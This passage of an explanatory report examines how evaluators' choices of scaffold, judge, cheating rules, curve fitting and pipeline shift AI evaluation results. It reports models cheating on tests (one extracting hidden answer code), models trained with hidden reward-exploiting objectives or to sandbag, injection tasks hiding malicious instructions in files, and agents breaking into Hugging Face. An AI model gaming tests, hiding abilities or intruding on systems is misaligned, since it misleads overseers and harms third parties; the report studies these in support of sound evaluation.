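The table also shows that one choice can hide the effect of another. Going from low to maximum effort raises the score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by less than one point with the Provider Adapter, because the score is already close to 100%. An analyst who varied the effort only with the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort doesn't matter. Across the twelve scores, the scaffold accounts for 85% of the variation and effort for 8%. The remaining 7% comes from the interaction between them and any random noise.

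Mixing the two scaffolds distorts comparisons between models. After Astra's release, a widely repeated comparison put its score at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%, which reduces the gap to 55 points. The technology site TNW included the original comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected the impression in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

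ARC Prize now reports both scores because it considers them answers to two different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all run on the same minimal software, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Each score suits a different decision. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends a shared setup for comparing systems and the strongest credible setup for finding out what a system can do. The strongest setup is usually more relevant to decisions about safeguards, because someone who wants to misuse a model can pick the scaffold that works best.

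Scores also depend on how many tokens the analyst lets the model use. OpenAI's playbook cites a test on simulated computer networks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### When outsiders got higher scores than developers

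Developers usually test their own models before release, but some outside testers have got much better results from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several cases, including one involving RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap between the teams may not be entirely due to how well each drew out the model's abilities.

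Meta concluded from its own tests that a model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have shown this.

In a third case, which involved no outside tester, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. This changed the estimand, as moving from a single attempt to pass@5 does, and a reader who thought both figures estimated the same thing would conclude that the model had improved greatly.

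These cases can't show how large the gap between developers' and outsiders' scores usually is. Stein-Perlman describes the examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, and an outside team that fails to beat the developer's score has little reason to write about it.

### Equally accurate judges, different results

An analyst's choice of LLM judge may change the results even when the judges have the same accuracy on a benchmark. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this by comparing models that each answered more than 60% of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 multiple-choice questions correctly. Each pair of models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to the models because the prompts were the same and the settings left no deliberate randomness.

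Yang and Wang had eight language models mark the essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. The original human marks had shown that the programme improved argumentative writing by 0.44 on a standardised scale. Yang and Wang kept the essays, the marking rubric and the statistical model the same and changed only the marker. All eight models' marks showed a significant improvement, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose marks agreed best with the human marks, with a correlation of 0.73, produced a fairly small estimate. The largest estimate, and the closest to the original, came from a model with a correlation of only 0.65.

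In a second reanalysis, the choice of labelling model changed the direction of the result. The original study had found that Russian state television tends to credit the country's officials with good economic news. Labels from some models supported this finding, but labels from others suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Neither of these is a safety evaluation, but Messing's LLM judges also disagreed on a safety benchmark, and the same statistical mechanism applies to evaluations in general. A judge's random errors make a difference between two groups harder to see, while errors that are more common in one group bias the comparison. Yang and Wang showed this by simulating a drug whose true effect was 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate gave 0.37 and 1.43, because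 one missed more cases among patients who took the drug and the other missed more among those who didn't.

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 dangerous requests and each give 200 harmful replies. Judge 1 misses 25% of Model A's harmful replies, perhaps because Model A phrases them politely, but only 1% of Model B's. Judge 2 misses 3% of Model A's and 30% of Model B's. Neither judge labels any harmless reply as harmful.

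| | Harmful replies, Model A | Harmful replies, Model B | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20.0% | 20.0% | |
| Judge 1 | 15.0% | 19.8% | 97.4% |
| Judge 2 | 19.4% | 14.0% | 96.7% |

Models A and B are equally safe, and both judges are about 97% accurate, but Model A looks safer when scored by Judge 1 and Model B looks safer when scored by Judge 2. To catch this, an analyst has to check a judge's errors separately for each model.

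### Judges that read transcripts

The transcript of an AI agent can run to hundreds of pages, and evaluators increasingly ask language models to read transcripts and report what the agent did. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, argue in *Transect* that this gives evaluators many choices that can affect the findings. They list four: the judge model, the rubric, the unit of analysis and the statistics computed from the judge's labels. Each choice may look defensible by itself, but together they can lead to a finding that another team could not reproduce.

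The unit of analysis is the least obvious of the four choices. Imagine an agent that takes 90 short actions to fix broken code and 10 long ones to think about hypotheses. If each short action uses 1,000 tokens and each long one uses 20,000, thinking about hypotheses takes up 10% of the agent's actions but 69% of its tokens. An evaluator who counts actions could report that the agent spent little effort on hypotheses, while one who counts tokens could report that it spent most of its effort on them.

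Transect is a software package that turns a transcript into a timeline of labelled activities. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. The agent and its 79 sub-agents generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work. The timeline shows mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained stage in which the agent generated hypotheses. This is a useful finding about the agent's research ability, but it depends on how the analyst defined the stages and which model applied the definitions.

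The package stores the definitions and the judge settings, so a second team can see what the first one chose. It can also have one judge label the same transcript repeatedly, to show how stable that judge is, or have several judges label it separately, to show whether the finding depends on which model the analyst picked. Another check renames the categories but keeps their definitions, to see whether the names alone influence the labels. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between judges doesn't make the labels correct, and that checking whether they are correct requires a standard such as labels from human experts.

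Their argument is about the number of choices, and it doesn't establish how much different teams' readings of the same transcript would differ. They do say that evaluators must measure the effect of arbitrary choices if others are to trust the findings.

### How a time horizon works

Analyzing the same run logs differently can change the headline number considerably. METR's time horizons are the best-documented example. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it is not how long a model can work alone.

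METR's test suite had 228 tasks until late 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's value instead. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

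Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability of success is one half.

The curve has to fit tasks of all lengths at once, so h can differ from the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. The critique *How to game the METR plot* explains that the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

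When the curve relating success rate to task length is shallow, small changes in success rate can move the horizon a lot. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon, the length of task it should complete four times out of five, of only about 70 minutes. These figures imply a slope (β) of about 0.6, which predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, which are longer than any in the suite. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and the slope stayed the same, the 50% horizon would nearly double, to almost 24 hours. Reclassifying a small share of the runs on long tasks can therefore change the horizon substantially.

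### Whether cheating counts

METR faced this problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) gives three estimates from the same runs.

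| Runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scorer by any means. Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard method, measures how often the model solves the task as intended when it is free to cheat. Leaving out the runs with cheating is meant to estimate how the model would perform if it never cheated, but this works only if those runs were otherwise like the rest. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving those runs out mostly removes runs that would have failed, which makes the model look too capable. If it cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, counting those runs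 as failures makes it look less capable than it is.

The estimates are so far apart partly because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR then had to fit the curve mainly to results from shorter tasks, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure. Either of the other estimates would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6, though a fair comparison would need to apply the same rule to both models.

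The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's playbook, its time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR's reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting the test.

Teams that agree on a rule could still disagree about which runs it covers. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. Another team might judge the same runs differently. How often a model cheats may also depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so choices made before the first run can determine how much the rule matters.

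The estimate varied by a factor of more than 20, and METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research.

### Other curves for the same results

METR's March 2026 study covered less dramatic choices. It followed the discovery that METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a term that favoured shallow curves. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then looked at other changes a reasonable analyst might make.

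| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| A different type of curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for others |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
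| Giving similar tasks full weight, or leaving out a set of very short tasks | less than 10% |

Improving a model's results on easy tasks can lower its estimated time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit. They make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing them allows a steeper curve, which gives a shorter horizon.

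Errors in the human completion times mainly affect the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length. With errors this large, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, so a model that completes them gets too much credit.

Correcting for these errors also reduces how much the type of curve matters for Opus 4.6. METR's usual curve gives a horizon of about 12 hours, while a version with the same slope for all models gives a little over 8. After the correction, they give 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The gap shrinks from more than three hours to 13 minutes, which a test that changed only the curve would miss.

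Most of these alternatives give results within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals reflect uncertainty from which tasks are in the suite, which METR considers larger than the uncertainty from the analysis. But nearly all the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of the best models, so their effects don't cancel out. When METR combined the correction for human times with several curves, with and without the public tasks, every estimate for Opus 4.6 was between about 5 and 8 hours, well below the published 12.

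Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians outside METR, reanalysed the same public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They questioned the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 models, they estimated how difficulty rises with human time and found that it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the version of METR's curve they compared it with. They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

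METR has since changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer. The longer tasks should make the far end of the curve depend less on assumptions. The open-ended tasks require new analyst choices because a program can't check the answers. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though other experts might have applied a lower standard.

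### How often teams would choose differently

All these experiments show that a choice can change scores, but none shows how often competent teams would choose differently. The analyst spread depends on both the size of the change and how teams divide between the options. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores at maximum effort differ by 36 points between the two scaffolds. If half of all teams used each scaffold and nothing else varied, the standard deviation across teams would be 18 points. If only one team in twenty used the Standard harness, it would be 8 points, and if every team used the same scaffold, it would be zero.

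Researchers running these experiments rarely choose alternatives by popularity. METR's March study tried its range of curves to show how much the outcome could vary. Sclar and colleagues' 76-point gap is between the best and worst layouts they tried, and few evaluators would have picked exactly those two. A multiverse analysis has the same weakness, because it includes every listed combination whether or not anyone would use it.

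Publication adds to the selection bias, because companies are more likely to announce that changing two settings tripled their score than that it made no difference. The published effects are therefore probably larger than the effect of a typical choice.

Changing one choice at a time also can't show which choices tend to occur together. A team that builds a powerful scaffold may also search its logs more thoroughly for cheating. The scaffold raises its scores and the search lowers them, so its final result could be close to that of a team that did neither.

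## Several teams testing the same AI model, 2024 to 2026

When several teams test the same model, the gaps between their scores reflect combinations of choices that real evaluators make. Government AI institutes ran the best-documented tests of this kind. These tests involved far fewer teams than the 70 in the brain-imaging study NARPS, too few to estimate precisely how much results vary between analysts. But the institutes published enough detail to show where many of the differences came from.

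### Three institutes test Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes this pilot in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. (The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.) The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so they used familiar public benchmarks, two of which they thought were probably too easy for the model.

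One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples.

| | First result | After shared debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together to explain the gap of more than five points. They traced it to output parsing and limits on the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning. After they fixed these problems, the standard deviation across the three institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The two institutes that used the same worked examples then scored within 0.2 points of each other. The UK's different examples may explain why its score stayed slightly lower, but other differences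 could have contributed.

The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so a model can fail by inventing one. The test's F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model included.

| | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | basic instructions and four worked examples | 77.5 |
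| US | detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

These scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainty that the UK and US reported for their own results. The US team had spent extra time optimising its prompt, so its score is better evidence of what the model can do with expert help. The UK's score is closer to what someone with a simple prompt would get. Both are reasonable things to measure, and there was no mistake to fix in this case.

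The largest gap between the institutes' scores was 6.5 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on SQuAD2.0. A reader who had only the scores could not have told whether a gap came from an error or a choice, and each institute would have looked equally confident in its own number. The teams could tell because they exchanged code and logs.

The 4.7-point gap is still a poor estimate of how much institutes would differ if they worked independently. The three teams met every week, and they deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0 to see the effect. The US team also changed two things at once, so its result can't show whether the detailed instructions or the step-by-step reasoning helped more.

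### People and LLM judges label the same runs

The network's third joint exercise moved from question answering to AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) says the exercise aimed mainly to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

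Half of the exercise examined whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests and sent the logs to the other institutes for labelling, so differences between the labels come from scoring, not from how each institute ran the model. The tests had 156 tasks, each in English and eight other languages, and two models attempted each task once. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read, and the rest were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. Human annotators marked each run as a pass or a fail, and so did two LLM judges.

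One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In some runs, for example, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then paused to ask the user a question. The human annotators failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not completed the request.

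Such disagreement can change which model looks better. The Japanese institute's chapter compares its own labels with one LLM judge's, and the table gives the results for the 25 innocent tasks in English.

| Share of runs that passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 68% | 28% |
| LLM judge | 68% | 72% |

The humans scored Model A 40 points above Model B, while the judge scored Model B 4 points above Model A. The judge gave higher scores than the humans only to Model B, so the effect of changing the grader depended on the model. With 25 tasks, the judge's 4-point gap means little, but the 44-point change in Model B's score is much too large to ignore.

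The human labels varied too. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run, and that some were more willing than others to mark a run as impossible to assess. The Japanese and Australian chapters allow a rough check, because both give English pass rates for the two models on five groups of tasks. (According to Japan's chapter, its model labels may differ from the main report's, but the figures match too closely for these to be different models.) In nine of the ten comparisons, the pass rates differ by the equivalent of one task at most. In the tenth, Japan reports that Model B passed 28% of the innocent tasks (seven tasks), while Australia reports 12% (three tasks).

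Seah and colleagues don't explain this gap. Australia attributes its low figure mainly to technical failures, in which the model stopped midway or did not complete a tool call, so the two teams may have treated those runs differently. The close agreement elsewhere is also limited evidence that the teams judged alike, because Australia and Japan were both checking labels that Singapore had already made, and equal totals can hide offsetting disagreements about individual tasks.

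### Prompts, token limits and temperature in the hacking tests

In the other half of the exercise, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on hacking tasks in which the agent has to find a secret string. They used 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. The institutes first ran a common baseline to align their set-ups. Each then varied different settings, so these results show the effects of single choices rather than the spread between institutes.

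Most of the settings mattered less than the teams had expected. They tried two alternative prompts, which had no significant effect in a statistical model fitted to all the variations. With these prompts, success rates on InterCode fell from 67.5% to about 62% or 63% for Model E, and from 56.5% to 55.6% or 50.8% for Model F. The estimates are uncertain enough that a real effect of a few percentage points could have gone undetected.

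Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up its whole budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. In the UK institute's tests on simulated networks, a much higher limit did improve performance. A stronger model can make better use of a large budget, so a setting that made no difference for one model may matter for the next.

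Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Model E did clearly worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (A summary at the end of the cybersecurity chapter reverses the two models, but the detailed results consistently show that E was the sensitive one.) The difference may come from how the evaluators configured the models rather than from the models themselves, because Model F ran with two other settings that prevent it from picking very unlikely words and Model E did not. In the fraud and leakage tests, Korea varied the temperature of another model from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect.

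Analysts also had to choose whether to count attempts affected by faults in the test environment. The prompt for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, and a more capable agent could have worked around many of these problems. But dropping the affected attempts would probably raise Model F's score by more than Model E's and narrow the gap between them.

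### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) is the most informative comparison so far. The Singapore and Korean institutes tested whether agents leak confidential data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. They agreed on the scenarios, the main features of the agent and the scoring criteria, but each built its own pipeline, partly to find out whether using different pipelines would change the findings.

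There were 12 scenarios, six from each institute. In one of Singapore's, the agent arranges a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that previous meeting include an internal remark about whether to sue the other company. To pass, the agent must remind its own colleagues about the possible lawsuit but keep the remark out of anything it sends to the other company. An LLM judge checked each run against yes-or-no criteria for correctness (whether the agent did the job) and safety (whether it kept the right information private).

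Both institutes tested the same three models, two closed (Models A and B) and one open (Model C), with ten runs per scenario. Both also used the same fourth model as the judge and to play the human user.

| | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Software | built in-house | based on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK institute |
| Limit on each run | 60 steps | 150 messages |
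| Tools, such as email and databases | imitations or local copies | live services or local copies |
| Simulated user | takes turns with the agent in conversation | replies when the agent calls a tool |

The institutes used the same judge and criteria, which left them little freedom in scoring. The differences between their results therefore mainly reflect how they ran the models. Institutes that also chose their own judges might differ more.

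### Splitting up the scores

The strictest measure is the share of runs that met all correctness and safety criteria. The results on Singapore's six scenarios were as follows.

| Fully correct and safe | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pipeline | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| Korea's pipeline | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Average | 15.8% | 46.7% | 25.0% | 29.2% |

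These six scores can be split into the same parts as the scores in the invented two-team examples, with the pipeline treated as the analyst. Model A averages 13.33 points below the overall mean, Model B 17.50 above it and Model C 4.17 below it. Singapore's pipeline averages 3.61 points above the mean and Korea's 3.61 below it. For Model B in Singapore's pipeline, adding the two effects to the mean predicts a score of 50.3%. The actual score was 58.3%, and the difference of 8.06 points (calculated before rounding) is the interaction.

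The next step is to square each part and add up the squares over the six scores. Each model's effect applies to two scores, and the pipeline effect applies to all six. Each model's leftovers in the two pipelines are equal in size and opposite in sign.

| Part | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 × (13.33² + 17.50² + 4.17²) | 1,003 | 78% |
| Pipeline | 6 × 3.61² | 78 | 6% |
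| Interaction, including noise | 2 × (2.78² + 8.06² + 5.28²) | 201 | 16% |

Results differ more between models than between pipelines, and both pipelines rank B first, C second and A third. Someone choosing between the models would therefore make the same choice with either institute's results. The decision would depend on the institute if a model had to handle at least half of the runs without a fault, because Model B meets that requirement in Singapore's results but not in Korea's.

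The share of individual correctness criteria met on Korea's six scenarios gives a very different picture.

| Correctness criteria met | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pipeline | 86.4% | 93.5% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Korea's pipeline | 90.2% | 84.5% | 74.2% | 83.0% |
| Average | 88.3% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% |

| Part | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
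|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 × (1.88² + 2.58² + 4.47²) | 60 | 26% |
| Pipeline | 6 × 3.45² | 71 | 31% |
| Interaction, including noise | 2 × (5.35² + 1.05² + 4.30²) | 96 | 42% |

(The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

The interaction is the largest part here, and the ranking changes between pipelines. Model A comes last in Singapore's pipeline and first in Korea's. The percentages are all fairly high and close together, so a difference of a few points can reorder the models.

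The same calculation for other measures in the study shows how much the shares depend on what the analyst decides to report.

| Scenarios and measure | Model | Pipeline | Interaction, including noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's, runs fully correct and safe | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| Singapore's, runs fully correct | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Korea's, runs fully correct and safe | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Korea's, correctness criteria met | 26% | 31% | 42% |
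| Korea's, safety criteria met | 86% | 12% | 2% |

On Singapore's scenarios, the two institutes agreed that Model B was the safest of the three models but disagreed about how it ranked on correctness. Model B was fully safe in 100% of runs in one pipeline and 98% in the other, while Models A and C were not fully safe in roughly half of theirs. Model B's rate of fully correct runs was the highest of the three in Singapore's pipeline (58.3%) and the lowest in Korea's (35.0%). It still ranked first on the combined measure in both pipelines because of its large safety advantage.

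On Korea's scenarios, the combined results were almost identical. Singapore counted 12, 20 and 10 fully correct and safe runs for the three models, and Korea counted 12, 19 and 11. But the same runs produced the 42% interaction when the measure was the share of correctness criteria met, so a single figure for the analyst's share would be misleading.

### Noise, unfinished runs and only two pipelines

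Baek and colleagues published only one total for each combination of model, pipeline and set of scenarios, so the interaction can't be fully separated from run-to-run noise. A rough estimate is possible for the first table, in which each score comes from 60 runs. If the runs are independent, each score has a standard error of about 5.6 points. Noise alone would then contribute about 62 to the interaction's sum of squares on average, compared with the actual 201. It would produce 201 or more only about 4% of the time, so there probably was a real interaction. The evidence for an overall difference between the pipelines is weaker, because noise alone would produce a sum of squares of 78 or more about 11% of the time. (Runs of the same scenario tend to end in similar ways, so these figures probably overstate the noise.)

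The same estimate isn't possible for the share of criteria met. An agent that gets stuck early fails several criteria at once, so 400 criteria from 60 runs contain much less information than 400 independent results.

The two institutes also reported unfinished runs differently. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore excluded four runs for Model A, five for Model B and eight for Model C because they had not finished within the limit. Korea's table lists no such runs. The totals show that each excluded run would have added six correctness criteria. If Singapore had counted these criteria as failed, its scores would have changed as follows.

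| Correctness criteria met, Singapore's pipeline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished runs left out | 86.4% | 93.5% | 89.7% |
| Unfinished runs count as complete failures | 81.3% | 86.5% | 79.0% |

The pipeline's share of the variation would then fall from 31% to less than 1%, while the model would account for 67% and the interaction for 33%. This assumption is extreme, since an unfinished run may have met some criteria. But the apparent difference between the pipelines' average scores could come mostly from a decision about 17 runs.

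After that adjustment, Model B still comes first in Singapore and Model A in Korea, but this difference could depend on just six other runs. In Korea's pipeline, six of Model B's 60 runs met no correctness criteria, while every one of Model A's runs met at least one. If those six runs failed for technical reasons and had six criteria each, leaving them out would raise Model B's score to 338 of 364 criteria, or 92.9%, and put it first in both pipelines. Nothing in the published results shows that the six runs were invalid, but someone would need to read the logs before concluding that the institutes really disagree about which model is best at these tasks.

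The hardest limitation to overcome is that there were only two pipelines. A standard deviation estimated from two values is a very poor guide to the spread among institutes in general. If pipeline averages follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Singapore and Korea had also agreed on the design beforehand, so their pipelines were probably more alike than those of two institutes that had not coordinated.

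### What could have made the pipelines differ

The software, limits, tools and simulated user all differed, so the study can't show which was responsible. The simulated user is a plausible cause because it sometimes interfered with the task. In the flight-booking scenario, it once confirmed a reservation that did not exist, and in another run it told the agent it would book the flight itself. Such a reply can make an agent lose correctness points through no fault of its own. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user began to act as the assistant, though those conversations generally recovered after a few turns.

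The pipelines also differed in how often they tested the agents' safety. For example, a safety criterion about the contents of an email does not apply if the agent never sends the email. The table gives the share of safety criteria on Singapore's scenarios that the judge marked as not applicable for reasons like this.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pipeline | 2.1% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
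| Korea's pipeline | 12.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The agents in Korea's pipeline more often failed to reach the point where they could have leaked something. When that happened, the institutes excluded the affected criteria from the safety score, so their scores cover slightly different situations even though they used the same scenarios and formula.

The judge is a less likely explanation. People reviewed a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement was much closer than in the third joint exercise, probably because the criteria were narrow and factual. Checking a criterion such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier than judging whether an agent behaved safely overall. But a run has to meet every criterion, so an error on any one of them can change the result. In Singapore's sample, the human and the judge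 agreed on all the criteria in only 91.7% of runs.

Agreement between the judge and human reviewers was lowest for Model B in Korea's pipeline, at 91.9% of criteria. Some of that model's low correctness score could therefore come from the judge, although the published rates don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. In one disagreement, an agent had to summarise a set of software issues without revealing sensitive details, but it read only their titles. The judge passed it for revealing nothing, while the human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never seen the sensitive details.

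### Teams that search for a hidden objective

In some evaluations, teams look for what is wrong with a model instead of scoring it. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and teams that haven't been told the flaw try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams detected the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward system. The organisers knew the right answer, as they did in the microarray project MAQC-II.

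Three successes out of four is weak evidence about how often teams in general would succeed, because the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. A team may also fail because of limited access rather than poor analysis. *AuditBench* notes that in another game, black-box access, which lets auditors send prompts and read the replies but not look inside the model, was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. If teams have different access, differences in their results reflect both access and skill.

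The same people cannot repeat the exercise because they already know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had ten specially trained models but only one team of auditors, so it could not estimate how often auditors would detect a model that hides its abilities.

Investigations of real incidents are even harder to compare. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined what had happened. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that the outside researchers could study only one week of the two-month episode.

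## Designing a many-team study of an AI safety evaluation

The institutes' joint tests each had two or three teams, which had agreed on much of the method beforehand. To measure how much independent evaluators differ, a study needs more teams, and they must not confer before they answer. Organisers can choose between three designs, each suited to a different question.

### Three designs

In the cheapest design, organisers run the models once and give every team the same logs, so the results differ only because of scoring and analysis. This design especially suits long tasks. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, long agent runs cost so much that evaluators can afford few repetitions, but any number of teams can read the log of a completed run.

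Alternatively, each team can get the tasks and access to the models and build its own pipeline, as Singapore and Korea did. This costs far more but also captures differences in elicitation. But when the teams disagree, the scores don't show which team is right.

Auditing games have a known right answer because the organisers planted the flaw. A many-team version should also include unaltered models, so that false alarms can be counted. Suppose there are three altered models and three unaltered ones. A team that reports a flaw in all six finds every planted flaw, but its reports don't distinguish the altered models from the unaltered ones. A team that finds two of the three planted flaws and clears all the unaltered models has done much better. The weakness of this design is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident in ordinary training.

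| | Same logs | Own pipelines | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams receive | finished logs | tasks and access to models | models, some with a hidden flaw |
| Results differ because of | scoring and analysis | elicitation, scoring and analysis | how teams search and what they count as proof |
| Known right answer | no | no | yes |
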